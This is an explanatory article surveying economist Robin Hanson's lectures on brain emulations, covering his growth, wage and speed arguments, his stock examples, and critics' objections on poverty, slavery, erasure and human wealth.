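# Robin Hanson's talks on brain emulations and the future of AI

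## Who Hanson is, what an em is, and where he has given the talks

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University in Virginia. Since at least 2012 he has lectured on a future in which computers run copies of human brains and the copies do nearly all the work. He calls the copies ems, from "emulation". In the lectures he assumes the copying technology exists and uses ordinary economics and other social science to work out what society would then look like. He has given versions of the talk to futurists, a scientific society, a libertarian think tank, a religious association and the TED conference. His book *The Age of Em*, which Oxford University Press published in 2016, covers the material most fully.

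### Hanson's background

Hanson studied physics and worked in computing before he became an economist. He earned master's degrees in physics and philosophy from the University of Chicago in 1984, then spent nine years researching artificial intelligence, Bayesian statistics (updating probabilities as evidence comes in) and hypertext publishing. According to his George Mason University biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, he did this research at the aerospace company Lockheed and at NASA. PSW Science's *The 2,308th Meeting of the Society* (2012), the record of a lecture he gave in Washington, adds that he did part of it independently. He earned a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology in 1997 and joined George Mason's economics faculty in 1999.

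Much of his other work concerns prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He was also a research associate of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024, which helps explain why Oxford is listed more than once among the venues below.

Hanson draws on this career in his talks. In 2017 he gave a talk called *The Age of Em* to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, a group that combines Mormon belief with an interest in remaking humanity through technology. He recalled being told as a physics student that social scientists "make all that stuff up". He said people in technology still tend to think so, and he wanted to show them how much an economist can work out about the consequences of a machine that does not exist yet.

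### What an em is

An em, or whole brain emulation, is a computer model of one particular human brain that responds to inputs as the original would. An older name for the same thing is an upload. Building one takes three technologies, which Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, listed for the Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of machine intelligence:

- computers that are cheap, fast and parallel, meaning that they carry out a great many calculations at once;
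- a way to scan an individual brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, so as to find out which cells of which type connect to which others;
- a model of each type of brain cell, describing how it takes signals in, changes its internal state and sends signals out.

Fitting the general cell models to a scan of one person's brain, cell by cell and connection by connection, gives a model of that whole brain that turns the same inputs into the same outputs as the original. With eyes, ears, hands and a mouth attached, it could hold a conversation or do a job. It would also have the person's memories up to the scan, so somebody would have to persuade it that it was now the emulation, as Hanson told the Mormon audience.

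In the same talk he explained the approach by describing two ways to move a program from an obsolete computer to a new one. A programmer could study the program, guess how it works and write something similar for the new machine. Or the programmer could write an emulator, software that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and then run the original program without understanding it at all. Conventional artificial intelligence corresponds to the first method and brain emulation to the second.

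The comparison shows what still has to be understood. A programmer can write an emulator without understanding the program it will run, but must know the old computer's basic operations exactly. In a brain, the behaviour of cells corresponds to those operations. Emulating a brain therefore doesn't require a theory of how it produces speech or judgement, but it does require cell models that are accurate enough. According to the PSW Science minutes of his Washington talk, Hanson said that a brain could be emulated at many levels of detail and that it was not yet clear which level was necessary. None of the three technologies is ready, and he usually guesses that they will be ready within roughly a century.

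Hanson uses a black-box assumption to keep the analysis manageable. People can run, stop, copy, erase, speed up or slow down an em, but they cannot edit it, merge two ems that have diverged, or transfer one person's musical skill to somebody else. At the Singularity Summit he said that he was describing an early era and that later ones might well manage such things. When a questioner there suggested that minds would eventually fuse into a single great individual, he replied that something like that would probably happen, "but not yet".

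He also puts aside two questions that had occupied most earlier writing on uploads, whether an em would be conscious and whether an em of a given person would be that person. He calls them fascinating, but his analysis depends on how ems behave. He uses "robot" to mean a factory-made machine that can replace people in most of their work. Ems are one kind of robot, and some of his conclusions would hold for any kind. Others depend on ems having once been human, since an em remembers a human life and still falls in love, argues and gossips.

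### From the 1994 article to the talks

Hanson tells his audiences that the idea of uploading is older than his work on it, and he had published on its economics long before the recorded lectures. In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) asked what would follow if people learned to copy brains before they learned to write human-level artificial intelligence from scratch. He was already comparing uploading to "porting" a program to a new platform. He also argued that a workable model must exist. He reasoned that physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and that brain states survive small disturbances, so each small unit of the brain should have some "good enough" description, though it may be hard to find. Hanson did not expect early attempts to go well, because models that got an important detail wrong, such as the hormonal regulation of emotion,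 would probably go mad or try to kill themselves.

Most of the article's economics follows from copying, which Hanson explains using the example of an upload who practises contract law. She is indifferent to whether there are more people like her, and somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She might well agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school, so it can earn a lawyer's wage at once. If that wage is far enough above the least she could live on, the copy can even borrow the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan. An upload who accepts this reasoning will keep making copies until the wage in her trade falls to her minimum. A few such uploads are enough to bring everyone's wage down to near the lowest that any of them will accept. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their work even though there are now more lawyers than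 before, and a large fraction of the profession consists of copies of her.

Two recurring ideas in the later talks come from that example: the subsistence wage, which just covers an em's hardware, energy and cooling, and the clan, which is all the ems copied from the same human. In the 1994 article, Hanson also describes teams copied together, the theft of minds, and small bodies to suit fast brains. On the engineering assumptions he borrowed, an upload about 7 millimetres tall could live some 260 times faster than a human while using about 16 watts, and it would glow in air.

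Some things changed between the article and the talks. In the article, Hanson guessed that an upload might reach the limits of its capacity to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience; by 2017 he was estimating that an em's useful career would last perhaps a century. More important for understanding the talks, he ended the article's summary with the advice that everyone could do better by accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, than by trying to delay or segregate them. In the lectures he instead presents a baseline scenario, his best guess at what happens if people do the least to prevent it, and tells listeners that he is not recommending it.

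Hanson returned to the subject in a London conference paper, *Economics of brain emulation* (Hanson, 2008), and in a series of lectures in 2012. *Em Econ 101* (2012), the Oxford Martin School's announcement of his June seminar, describes the gap he meant to fill. People who did consider the social effects of ems, it says, "gravitate toward heaven or hell scenarios" or invent a new economics for the purpose. He then spoke at the Singularity Summit, to an audience that, he remarked, had already discussed uploads a great deal. On 7 December he spoke at a public meeting of the Philosophical Society of Washington, and he writes in *Dec 7 DC Em Econ Talk* (Hanson, 2012) that he was told it was among the society's best attended of the year. Later that month he spoke at an Oxford conference on the impacts of artificial general intelligence and, a few days after it, at a three-hour session in London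 with Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype. In *Em Econ, London Style*, Hanson links to slides for both and warns that the London audio is bad.

The book led to a second series of talks in 2016 and 2017. The science journalist Ronald Bailey was the discussant at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. In *Ronald Bailey and Robin Hanson Talk Robot Overlords at Cato*, he reports that he concentrated on whether ems would resist being erased. By then Hanson had a standard set of examples. One was a plumber who remembers working two hours a day, because a thousand copies of him each do one two-hour job. Hanson used it at the Singularity Summit in 2012 and again in both the Mormon and the TED talks of 2017.

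Hanson's interests have since moved towards falling fertility and what he calls cultural drift, but he still speaks about ems. *What if Cheap Emulations?* (Hanson, 2023) is a recording of his talk at a Foresight Institute workshop for people working on brain emulation. In 2026 he gave an Age of Em talk at the institute's Vision Weekend in Puerto Rico, where he also gave a short talk on cultural drift, according to Foresight Institute's *Robin Hanson*.

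### The record of the talks

Hanson said in 2017 that he had given over a hundred talks on the subject, so any list is a selection. According to his university biography, he has given 400 invited talks on all subjects. The table covers only lectures and seminars, though the published record has far more of his interviews about ems. George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a list he keeps himself, includes these interviews from 2011 onwards, along with reviews and news items.

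| Date | Event | Audience | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2012 | "Em Econ 101", Oxford Martin School | University seminar | Notice |
| 2012 | Singularity Summit | Futurists and technologists | Video; transcript with questions |
| 7 December 2012 | Philosophical Society of Washington, Cosmos Club | General public, 137 present | Minutes, slides, audio, video |
| December 2012 | Conference on artificial general intelligence, Oxford | Conference audience | Slides, audio, video |
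| Probably by June 2013 | TEDxTallinn, Estonia | General public | Video, about 19 minutes |
| 2016 | Cato Institute, Washington | Policy audience | Video, with discussant |
| By July 2016 | Initiative on the Digital Economy, MIT | Research seminar | Short summary |
| 27 September 2016 | Fall for the Book festival, George Mason University | Book festival; television | C-SPAN recording, aired 30 October |
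| 19 October 2016 | Future of Humanity Institute seminar, Oxford | University seminar | Notice |
| 2016 or later | TEDxNorrköping, Sweden | General public | Video |
| 2017 | Mormon Transhumanist Association | Religious futurists | Video, 54 minutes; transcript |
| April 2017 | TED2017 | TED conference and online viewers | Video; transcript |
| June 2017 | Festival of Ideas, Bristol | General public | Notice |
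| 2023 | Foresight Institute emulation workshop | Emulation specialists | Recording; summary |
| 2026 | Foresight Institute Vision Weekend, Puerto Rico | Foresight Institute gathering | Recording |

These records are not equally good evidence of what Hanson said. A transcript gives his words, but a notice, such as Oxford Martin School's *The age of Em* (2016) or Watershed's *When Robots Rule The Earth* (2017) for the Bristol event, gives only what he or his publisher intended the evening to be about, and these two share whole paragraphs of publicity for the book. Minutes are somewhere in between. The Washington secretary recorded Hanson as suggesting that emulation may be possible by mid-century, but Hanson's own abstract for that evening gives the timing as "sometime in roughly a century". He may have said both, but the abstract is the safer guide to his view. Klein (2016), in *Q&A With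 Robin Hanson*, spends a few lines on the MIT seminar and then prints an interview, whose answers were not part of the lecture.

Hanson has spoken about ems both at TED's main conference and at TEDx events, which are organised locally under TED's licence. The short talk that most people know, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?* (2017), comes from that year's main conference, according to TED's description. At least two of his TEDx talks are also about ems. One is "The Next Great Era: Envisioning a Robot Society", from TEDxTallinn, which is included in a video listing, *the science of brain emulation societies*. This is probably the talk that 33rd Square's *Robin Hanson Envisions a Future Robot Society* (2013) featured in June 2013, crediting TEDx. Another is *What If Everything Changed?*, from TEDxNorrköping, which is undated but whose description lists the 2016 book.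 A further TEDx talk, *The great filter* (2014), is instead about the obstacles that may keep lifeless matter from giving rise to a civilisation visible across space.

The table leaves out two more appearances because details are missing. The notes to Hanson's 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, link to a Google talk on *The Age of Em*, but its date and recording are unconfirmed, and Hanson's media list has no entry for it. The details of a 2016 talk at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey are equally hard to confirm. The science writer John Horgan interviewed Hanson that year for Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, but that is a published interview and can't substitute for the talk.

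## The case Hanson makes to his audiences

Of these records, the transcripts of the 2012 Singularity Summit talk and the 2017 lecture to the Mormon Transhumanist Association are detailed enough to follow the argument step by step. In both, Hanson states his working assumptions before describing how ems would live.

### Working assumptions

Hanson told the Summit that he was trying not to be contrarian or original, and would apply standard economics to a strange case. In 2017 he explained that he goes through academic fields one at a time, applies the standard results of each to ems, and moves on when the analysis gets hard. He compared this to looking for lost keys under the lamppost, and said that theorists everywhere do the same. As a result, the scenario is detailed where existing theory is easy to apply and thin elsewhere.

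Hanson's main tool is supply and demand, which assumes many buyers and sellers and little regulation. He uses a competitive market as a reference point because, he says, economists predict those best. He doesn't claim that ems would have no regulation or concentrations of power. He warned the Mormon audience that this approach describes a world where no one is in charge, and that in such worlds "things can happen that nobody likes".

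Hanson also describes a settled period after the upheaval of the transition, because people who are used to their world behave more predictably than people who are anxious about its future. He assumes that ems are black boxes that nobody can edit or merge, so they remain recognisably human and findings about human behaviour still apply.

Hanson also says he can predict so much about ems because he expects them to be poor. In the TED talk, which has a transcript on the language-learning site HOPE English, he says that predicting what rich creatures do requires knowing a lot about what they want, while poor ones mostly do what it takes to survive.

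### The growth argument

Hanson opened the 2017 lecture with a chart of the American economy over a few years, then widened the view to the world economy over half a century, then several thousand years, and finally all of human history. He reads that history as a series of eras, each with its own steady rate of exponential growth. The hunter-gatherer economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy doubled about every 1,000, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Each transition to a new era took less time than the economy of the previous era took to double.

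Hanson extrapolates from two earlier jumps in economic growth. Farming economies grew 250 times faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies grow about 67 times faster than farming ones. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks (dividing by 250) and twelve weeks (dividing by 67). In 2017 Hanson rounded this to a month. On the book's website he writes of "every few weeks", and at TED he said that the em economy would grow roughly a hundred times faster than ours, which implies a doubling time of about eight weeks.

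When a Mormon listener asked how long the age of em would last, Hanson replied that past eras had each run for a similar number of doublings and that about 20 was the most he would project. If the economy doubled every month, 20 doublings would take 20 months, hence his "year or two". The economy would then be about a million times larger. This estimate depends heavily on rounding the doubling time to a month, since 20 doublings would take 14 months at three weeks each but four and a half years at twelve weeks each.

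Two past jumps are not many to extrapolate from, and the charts don't show what would cause a third. Hanson suggests the cause could be a machine that can replace workers.

### Why wages fall while the economy grows

Today's economy needs both machines and people, but factories can make only the machines. Hanson said in 2012 that one worker with 1,000 machines isn't much more productive than one with 500. In a textbook model where capital earns a third of all income, doubling the machines alone raises output by about a quarter, while doubling machines and workers together doubles it. So most growth today comes from better machines. If factories could also make workers, the economy could grow about as fast as the factories could produce.

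Falling computer prices would add to this. A questioner at the Summit pointed out that the cost of running an em would keep dropping. Hanson agreed, and suggested that computers may improve with the number people make and use rather than with time. If so, faster growth would make ems cheaper sooner.

The same abundance pushes ems' pay down to the subsistence wage, as in Hanson's 1994 example of the copied lawyer. No employer will then pay a human more than it costs to rent an em who does the job equally well. Another questioner asked whether falling wages contradicted rapid growth. Hanson replied that the number of workers would rise much faster than wages fell. If there were a thousand times as many workers, each earning a tenth as much, total pay would still be a hundred times higher.

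An em living at subsistence level could still have a beautiful body and a luxurious office, with no hunger or disease, because pleasant virtual surroundings take very little computing. It would spend most of its time at its desk, though. Just as most people a thousand years ago worked to produce food, clothing and heat, most ems would work to produce what ems need, such as computer hardware, cooling pipes and communication lines. Slow projects would lose their appeal. Hanson noted that the opportunity cost of a year-long trip to Mars would be "just ridiculous", because with monthly doublings, capital tied up for a year would miss out on roughly 4,000-fold growth.

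### How fast an em would run

An em can think faster if somebody pays for more hardware. Hanson assumes that the cost rises in proportion to speed over a very wide range, up to ten million times human speed in the 2012 talk, so a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed in that range. Even at that constant cost, he thinks distance will keep ems from all running as fast as possible.

A human takes about a tenth of a second to react, so people in a virtual meeting don't notice a delay shorter than that. An em running *s* times faster notices delays *s* times shorter. The signal has to travel out and back at no more than the speed of light, *c*, so the greatest distance at which two such ems can meet without noticing a lag is about

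0.1 seconds × *c* ÷ (2 × *s*).

The table applies this formula, and also converts calendar time into time as the em experiences it.

| Speed-up | Greatest meeting distance | Calendar time for one subjective year | How long a one-month doubling feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human) | 15,000 km | 1 year | 1 month |
| 16 | 940 km | 23 days | 16 months |
| 256 | 59 km | 34 hours | 21 years |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 9 hours | 83 years |
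| 1 million | 15 m | 32 seconds | 83,000 years |
| 16.8 million | 0.9 m | 2 seconds | 1.4 million years |

The figures Hanson gave in the 2012 talk agree. They were 1,000 km at 16 times human speed, 60 km at 256 times and one metre at 16 million times. His remark that humans can meet anyone on Earth without noticing a delay is slightly overstated, because the far side of the planet is 20,000 km away. Signals in optical fibre also travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, which shortens every distance in the table.

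If an em runs too slowly, its job may change soon after it finishes training. At human speed, an em would barely have begun a career before the age of em ended. Hanson weighs this against the drawbacks of crowding together, and his best guess is that the typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed. A one-month doubling of the economy would then feel like 83 years, which he rounds to a century, so ems would see their world change more slowly than people see theirs change now. Their meeting distance would be 15 km, about the size of a city. That fits his prediction that most ems would live in a few very dense cities, with the fastest in the expensive middle.

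The two drawbacks don't narrow the speed to 1,000 times human very precisely. At 300 times human speed, a doubling of the economy would still feel like 25 years, and at 5,000 times, an em could still hold meetings across three kilometres. A more precise estimate would need figures for rents and for how quickly skills go out of date, and Hanson gives neither in the talks.

Ems who work together would tend to choose the same speed, and Hanson expects these groups to become social classes. Fast ems would be richer, occupy the best locations and win arguments, which are the usual marks of high status. Any with physical bodies would be small, because a body has to respond as quickly as the mind controlling it. An em running at 16 times human speed would need a body 16 times shorter than a human's. Retirees would be at the other end, running slowly because it is cheap. He compares them to the ghosts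 of literature, who are all around but know little, influence little and are obsessed with the past.

### The stock examples

Hanson uses a few examples to explain the stranger parts of this world. To explain memory, he describes a plumber with a thousand copies, each doing a two-hour job. All but one of the copies end each day, and the survivor remembers only his own two hours. Hanson told the Mormon audience that the plumber was in fact working "over 99% of the time", and at TED he said "well over 99 percent".

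The figure is about right, though it depends on whether sleep counts. The copies work a total of 2,000 hours each day, and the survivor spends another 22 hours resting, sleeping or at leisure, so work makes up 98.9 per cent of the total. If he sleeps for eight hours and those hours are excluded, work makes up 99.3 per cent.

Employers would like the arrangement because somebody has to pay for the hours a worker spends resting, and here those hours are about one per cent of the total. When a listener asked how long working hours could be compatible with so much leisure, Hanson said that the plumber was misremembering. Another listener compared this to *The Truman Show*, the film about a man who doesn't know that his life is a television programme, and doubted that ems could fail to notice. Hanson replied that they would know perfectly well if asked, but he thought they would be fooling themselves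 a little, as people do to feel all right about going to work every morning.

Hanson uses the example of a party drug to explain how a short-term copy would feel about ending. Somebody takes the drug at the start of a party and will remember nothing of the evening. Near the end, that person could think "I'm about to die", or could expect to carry on tomorrow without the memory. Hanson predicts that ems would take the second view of their short-term copies, "not because it's philosophically correct" but because ems who think that way would do better in a competitive world. His forecast therefore requires only that there be enough people with that attitude to copy from, whether or not the attitude is right.

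If a copy ends, though, its friends and colleagues may be annoyed that the surviving version has forgotten what they said. Hanson's solution is to copy whole teams, which work together and then end or retire together. In 2012 he suggested teams of a hundred or a thousand, with most of an em's friends and lovers inside the team.

Hanson also uses an example to show that copying could make new institutions possible. A president wants to invade Iraq but says that the reasons are secret. The president and a citizen each send a copy of themselves into a sealed safe, where the president's copy explains the reasons in full. Only one bit of information leaves the safe, a yes or no from the citizen's copy on whether the reasons were persuasive. The reasons stay secret, and the citizen gets a verdict from somebody who was the same person a moment earlier.

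According to the HOPE English transcript, Hanson concluded at TED that "now you can know there is a good reason." That conclusion is too strong, because the citizen learns only that the president's case would have persuaded them, and forged evidence might also persuade a copy shut in a safe.

Hanson argues that most ems would descend from a few hundred humans, because employers could copy the best workers as often as they liked and would have little reason to use anyone else. A Mormon listener objected that people value uniqueness and would pay for it. Hanson answered that in most workplaces "creativity looks like error". He also compared workers with ordinary products, saying that buyers in most industries want some variety but not much, and that a dozen or so producers usually dominate. Labour is the exception today, he said, only because employers can't copy people.

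The comparison supports a small number of sources for each kind of work, but not a particular total. In 2012 Hanson suggested about 300, or one in every 23 million people then alive. He thinks ems would be as exceptional among humans as Nobel laureates or Olympic champions. They would also know one another unusually well. He told the Summit that an em might never have met a particular George, but would have met other Georges and would know his history and tastes.

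In 2017 Hanson also predicted ems' attitudes. Farming required habits that foragers would have found alien, and in his account religion and strong pressure to conform helped people accept them. As industrial societies became rich, they drifted back towards forager attitudes about things like leisure and democracy. Ems would be poor again and living in strange new ways, so he expects them to be more like farmers, with more religion and less democracy.

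### The dispute over fast bosses

In the 2012 talk, Hanson imagined a firm of 341 people in which every four workers share a boss, every four bosses share a higher boss, and so on. The firm has 256 workers, 64 line managers and 21 senior managers, who spend most of their time in meetings. If the firm used ems, one manager running 21 times faster could do all 21 senior jobs. The senior managers' meetings with each other would disappear, and subordinates could speed up briefly when they met with him. Hanson concluded that firms could grow larger without losing coordination.

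People discussing the talk online asked why only the boss should be fast. One proposed a firm of 16 workers, four line managers and a chief executive, all running 16 times faster than humans. It would do the same work as a firm of 321 minds for about the same computing cost, but with only 21 minds to store. This matters in Hanson's breakdown of an em's costs because, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains, an em that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but around the same amount of memory.

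One of Hanson's replies was that fast ems have to live close together on expensive land, so they wouldn't run faster than their work required. The objector answered that even on cheap land a fast em would have millions of others within reach. Hanson responded that each task involves particular people, and that most tasks need to be done at a particular time, with little reward for finishing much sooner.

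Location can't explain why workers are slow in Hanson's own example. At 21 times human speed, ems could meet across 700 km, which is far wider than any city. Location matters more if ordinary workers run at 1,000 times human speed, because the boss would then run at 21,000 times and could meet only with people within about 700 metres. Timing is a good answer for physical jobs, which Hanson puts at about a fifth of the total, because a faster mind doesn't make a supertanker turn sooner. For office work the objection is harder to answer, unless memory is very cheap or the firm needs many different specialists, such as translators of 256 languages. One mind may still coordinate a firm better than 21 minds could, but that alone doesn't explain why the firm's workers should be slow.

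### How the talk has changed

At the Summit in 2012, Hanson briefly defined uploads, gave his assumptions and described what he would expect of any large, rich future, such as bigger organisations and more specialised work. He then covered robots in general, including falling wages and rapid growth, and then ems in particular. This order separates the conclusions that depend on ems from those that would hold for any machine that replaces workers.

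He also spent time on inequality and mind theft, which later audiences heard little about. He estimated that the richest person alive owned about 0.02 per cent of the world's wealth, and projected 3 per cent for the richest person in an em world. Fortunes now tend to break up after their owners die, but ems could live indefinitely. Someone who stole a copy of an em could torture or interrogate it, or put it to work competing with the original, who had paid for the training. Some ems might respond by letting anyone copy them for the price of the hardware. Other ems could then charge extra only for what they did better than these free copies.

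By 2017 Hanson put the growth charts first, and he told the Mormon audience that he would skip inequality to reach his last slide. He had also added the party drug and the safe since the Summit. At TED he dropped the charts and opened with three possible routes to human-level AI: better software built up gradually, a powerful new theory of intelligence, and copying the brain. He kept the plumber, the party and the safe but gave each only a few sentences, and he reduced the argument about farmers to the word "religious" in a list of em traits.

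Hanson's talks for the Foresight Institute present the same scenario. The institute also lists a 2022 talk on the economic implications of emulations. According to its summary of the 2023 workshop talk, Hanson again applies academic consensus and supply and demand, and expects a transition of less than a decade and ems copied mostly from the most productive humans. He gave the 2026 talk under the book's full title.

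### Declining to judge

Hanson ends without saying whether the em world would be good. He told the Mormon audience that people from a thousand years ago would love or hate the present depending on the first few things they heard about it, and that listeners should learn more before judging ems. In the em world's favor, he said that a vast population would find their lives worth living, without pain or hunger and with less fear of death. The drawbacks he listed were subsistence wages, a great many copies that end or retire, more inequality and larger bureaucracies. He concluded by telling listeners who didn't like this future to "change it."

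In the questions afterwards, somebody asked how to do that. Hanson said the most straightforward way would be a strong world government that could check what everybody's computers were running, which he called "possible, but dangerous".

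## Objections to the em world: poverty, slavery and the fate of humans

Hanson also brings up worldwide control when listeners ask whether ems have to be poor. Ems are poor in his scenario because anyone may copy a useful worker, and most remedies that audiences suggested would not restrict copying.

### Poverty and population control

At the 2012 Singularity Summit, Hanson said the economy could grow fast while wages fell because the number of workers would soar. He added that a low typical wage leaves more room between the typical em and the richest. Neither point explains why anybody would keep making workers until pay reached the minimum. Bill Woolsey raised this problem in a comment under a blog post by Bryan Caplan (2016), Hanson's colleague at George Mason, who wrote a series of posts against the book. Woolsey said that human populations used to grow until wages fell to subsistence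 because sexual desire produced children, and that birth control broke that link. Ems don't make copies as a side effect of anything they enjoy, so he asked why their numbers should explode.

In Hanson's 1994 article, a loan to a copied lawyer illustrates how lenders and employers can profit from funding copies even if no em wants descendants.

A listener in 2017 suggested that solar power could make everybody rich. Hanson replied that solar cells are capital, and that people who own enough capital can live off the return. But cheap energy also makes ems cheaper to run, so their number would grow until wages again covered only the cost of running them. He said everyone in a small population could be rich, but keeping it small would take "really quite intrusive" global control.

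Another listener asked whether a universal basic income might slow or prevent the age of em. Hanson said a fund that paid every em would soon run out if ems could freely copy themselves. If every em made one copy, the population would double, and after ten doublings each share would be about a thousandth of its original size. Limiting the population would save the fund, but it would also keep labour scarce, so wages would stay high even without a basic income.

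This reply is a good objection to a fund that includes ems. But the questioner was worried about people who lose their jobs too fast to prepare for retirement, and humans can't copy themselves. If a fund for humans alone began by taking 10 per cent of world output, and output doubled every month, the same payments would take less than 0.003 per cent after a year. Such a fund would need no population control, but it would need a government that can tax ems. Hanson expects most ems to live in a few cities, so most governments would have hardly any to tax.

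Hanson also told the Mormon audience that subsistence wages are "the usual case in history". Caplan had already objected to a similar passage in the book, writing that no middle-class parent would feel better on hearing that their child would live as nearly every animal has lived. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that it wasn't his job to make readers like the scenario. The historical precedent makes the forecast more believable, but not more attractive. It is more reassuring that poor ems, unlike poor people in the past, would have no hunger or disease, though this holds only if nobody has a reason to make them suffer.

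### Slavery and consciousness

A Mormon listener asked what would change if ems were legally property. Hanson thought most things wouldn't. Slaves are most valuable when wages are high, because the owner keeps the difference between the wage and the cost of upkeep. When wages fall to subsistence, that difference disappears, and a slave costs about as much as a free worker. The listener then imagined technology that stops ems from revolting. Hanson replied that if free workers cost the same and revolt less, an employer might as well hire them.

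Hanson treats slavery as a way to save on wages, whereas Caplan treats it as a way to get more work out of each worker, which would be profitable even if wages were at subsistence level. Caplan starts from the claim that most people, and so most legal systems, wouldn't regard ems as human. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he expects people to treat ems much as they treat video game characters. He also argues that people would decide whom to copy, and that docile slaves would be the most profitable.

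Caplan argues that rule by fear is usually limited because owners don't know how much a slave can do. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine slaves in ten. Copying would let owners find out what a slave can do. Caplan imagines an employer who runs a few dozen copies with their lives at stake, sees what they achieve, and then demands as much from every other copy under threat of horrible pain.

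Hanson replied that most people in history haven't been slaves, and that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical work. He thinks the best model for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who have quite different motives. Caplan pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly. In his reply, he added that research on motivation mostly studies workers who can quit.

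Caplan is right about that, and his point also applies to Hanson's model workers, since they can all leave their jobs. But a single weapons programme is weak evidence that terror works for creative people in general. An owner could use his copying test to decide what to demand when thousands of copies do similar jobs, but it is less useful for a new design or a research problem. The test copies would already have done that work, and the owner would learn little from their results about how long the next problem should take. Fear would therefore be most useful for repetitive jobs, and an economy of copies would have plenty of those.

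Hanson's appeal to history is also open to question. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Bradley Hansen (2016) wrote that a summary Hanson had posted of the literature on slavery was too quick, and that some of its statements were wrong and others debatable.

Hanson separately argues that the first ems would have to be volunteers, because early scanning would probably destroy the brain, and that volunteers would have to expect not to be enslaved. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he says that either the first people scanned regard ems as human or somebody kills them against their will. That is a good reason to doubt that em society would start with mass slavery, but a weaker reason to think later copies would be safe from it, since their owners may have promised nothing. Hanson also told the Mormon audience that employers would soon want young, flexible minds, and he foresaw a conflict over "seeking five-year-olds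 to destructively scan", who can't volunteer in the sense his argument requires.

Caplan claimed that if employers copied the most robot-like people and enslaved them, at least 90 per cent of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan reported that 80 per cent of their details were wrong. Hanson counted 63 per cent from the same details, and said that half of those errors arose because Caplan took "robot-like" very literally, as if ems had no human personality and never disagreed with one another.

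Selection can't produce creatures like that, because under the black-box assumption an employer can pick a docile human but can't edit one, and docile people still have friends, moods and opinions. Hanson notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked about 70 hours a week in the early nineteenth century, yet remain recognisable to us. Even so, by his own count, roughly 30 per cent of the details Caplan checked would fail for other reasons.

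Caplan's first complaint was that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". Caplan argued that an author who was really agnostic about whether ems are conscious would give half the book to biological humans, and he put the actual share at about 2 per cent. Hanson replied that very little happens to humans during the em era. Caplan found this bizarre, since humans become rich and idle almost overnight in the scenario, and he wanted to know what would happen to their families, politics and religion.

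The page count is weak evidence, because somebody who thought ems weren't conscious could still study them for the work they do. Whether humans think ems are conscious does matter a good deal to the forecast if humans write the first laws and own the first computers, though Hanson said at the Summit that humans might not think of ems as conscious, "but that hardly matters". Whether ems are in fact conscious also affects how to judge the result. Hanson counts a vast population with lives worth living in the em world's favour, but that is a benefit only if ems experience those lives, which Caplan doubts.

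### Erasure, memory and variety

At the Cato Institute, Bailey asked whether ems would resist being erased. This question is harder for Hanson than the one about wages, because so many copies in his scenario last only a few hours. He answers that employers could watch how a candidate's copies behave as their time runs out and stop copying anyone who resists. With billions of humans to choose from, employers could plausibly find a few hundred who accept erasure. Their acceptance would make the system work, but it wouldn't settle whether a copy loses anything by ending.

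Hanson also suggests that copies could retire instead, at perhaps a thousandth of their working speed. But short-term copies would accumulate quickly. Hanson's plumber would add 999 retirees every day, who together would use about as much computing as one em at full speed. His thousand two-hour jobs use as much as 83 ems running around the clock, so after 83 days the retirees would cost as much to run as the work, not counting storage. They would have to run far more slowly than a thousandth of working speed, or eventually end.

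The same plumber example prompted the 2017 questions about false memories of leisure. Hanson added then that ems would probably like their work, since the most productive people today tend to be workaholics. The memories are a bigger problem for his claim that ems would find their lives worth living, because a survivor who remembers one job in a thousand is a poor judge of the other 999. It would be better to ask the copies who did those jobs near the end of their two hours.

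The listener who defended uniqueness also argued that if people value scarcity, unusual ems should earn more than subsistence wages. Hanson observed that employers pay the most for graduates of elite universities, and that these universities do the most to make people uniform. His point fits many office jobs better than it fits music or sport, where audiences pay for a particular performer. An em singer could keep her pay up by refusing to make many copies of herself, but how high it stayed would depend on the next-best singer, who might work for just the cost of the hardware.

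### Whether humans would keep their wealth

Hanson expects humans to stop working all at once and live on their investments, as retirees do now. He says workers today could kill retirees and take their savings, but doing so would threaten institutions everyone relies on. The comparison is imperfect because workers expect to grow old, while no em expects to become human. In a passage of the book that Caplan quotes, Hanson answers that em retirees would be vulnerable in similar ways. Ems would then have a selfish reason to protect slow owners of capital, although a law could protect retired ems but not humans.

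Slowness is another danger. Hanson told a Mormon listener that retirement homes might cheat slow ems, who wouldn't be watching closely enough to notice. A human would be about a thousand times slower than a typical working em.

Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, and concluded that the risk was about 40 per cent per calendar year. That figure requires about 100 generations a year, because the risk over *n* generations is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. Ems running at Hanson's typical speed experience 1,000 subjective years in a calendar year, so the result depends on how long a generation is.

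| Length of an em generation | Generations per calendar year | Risk in one year | Risk in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 subjective years | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 25 subjective years | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 100 subjective years | 10 | 5% | 10% |

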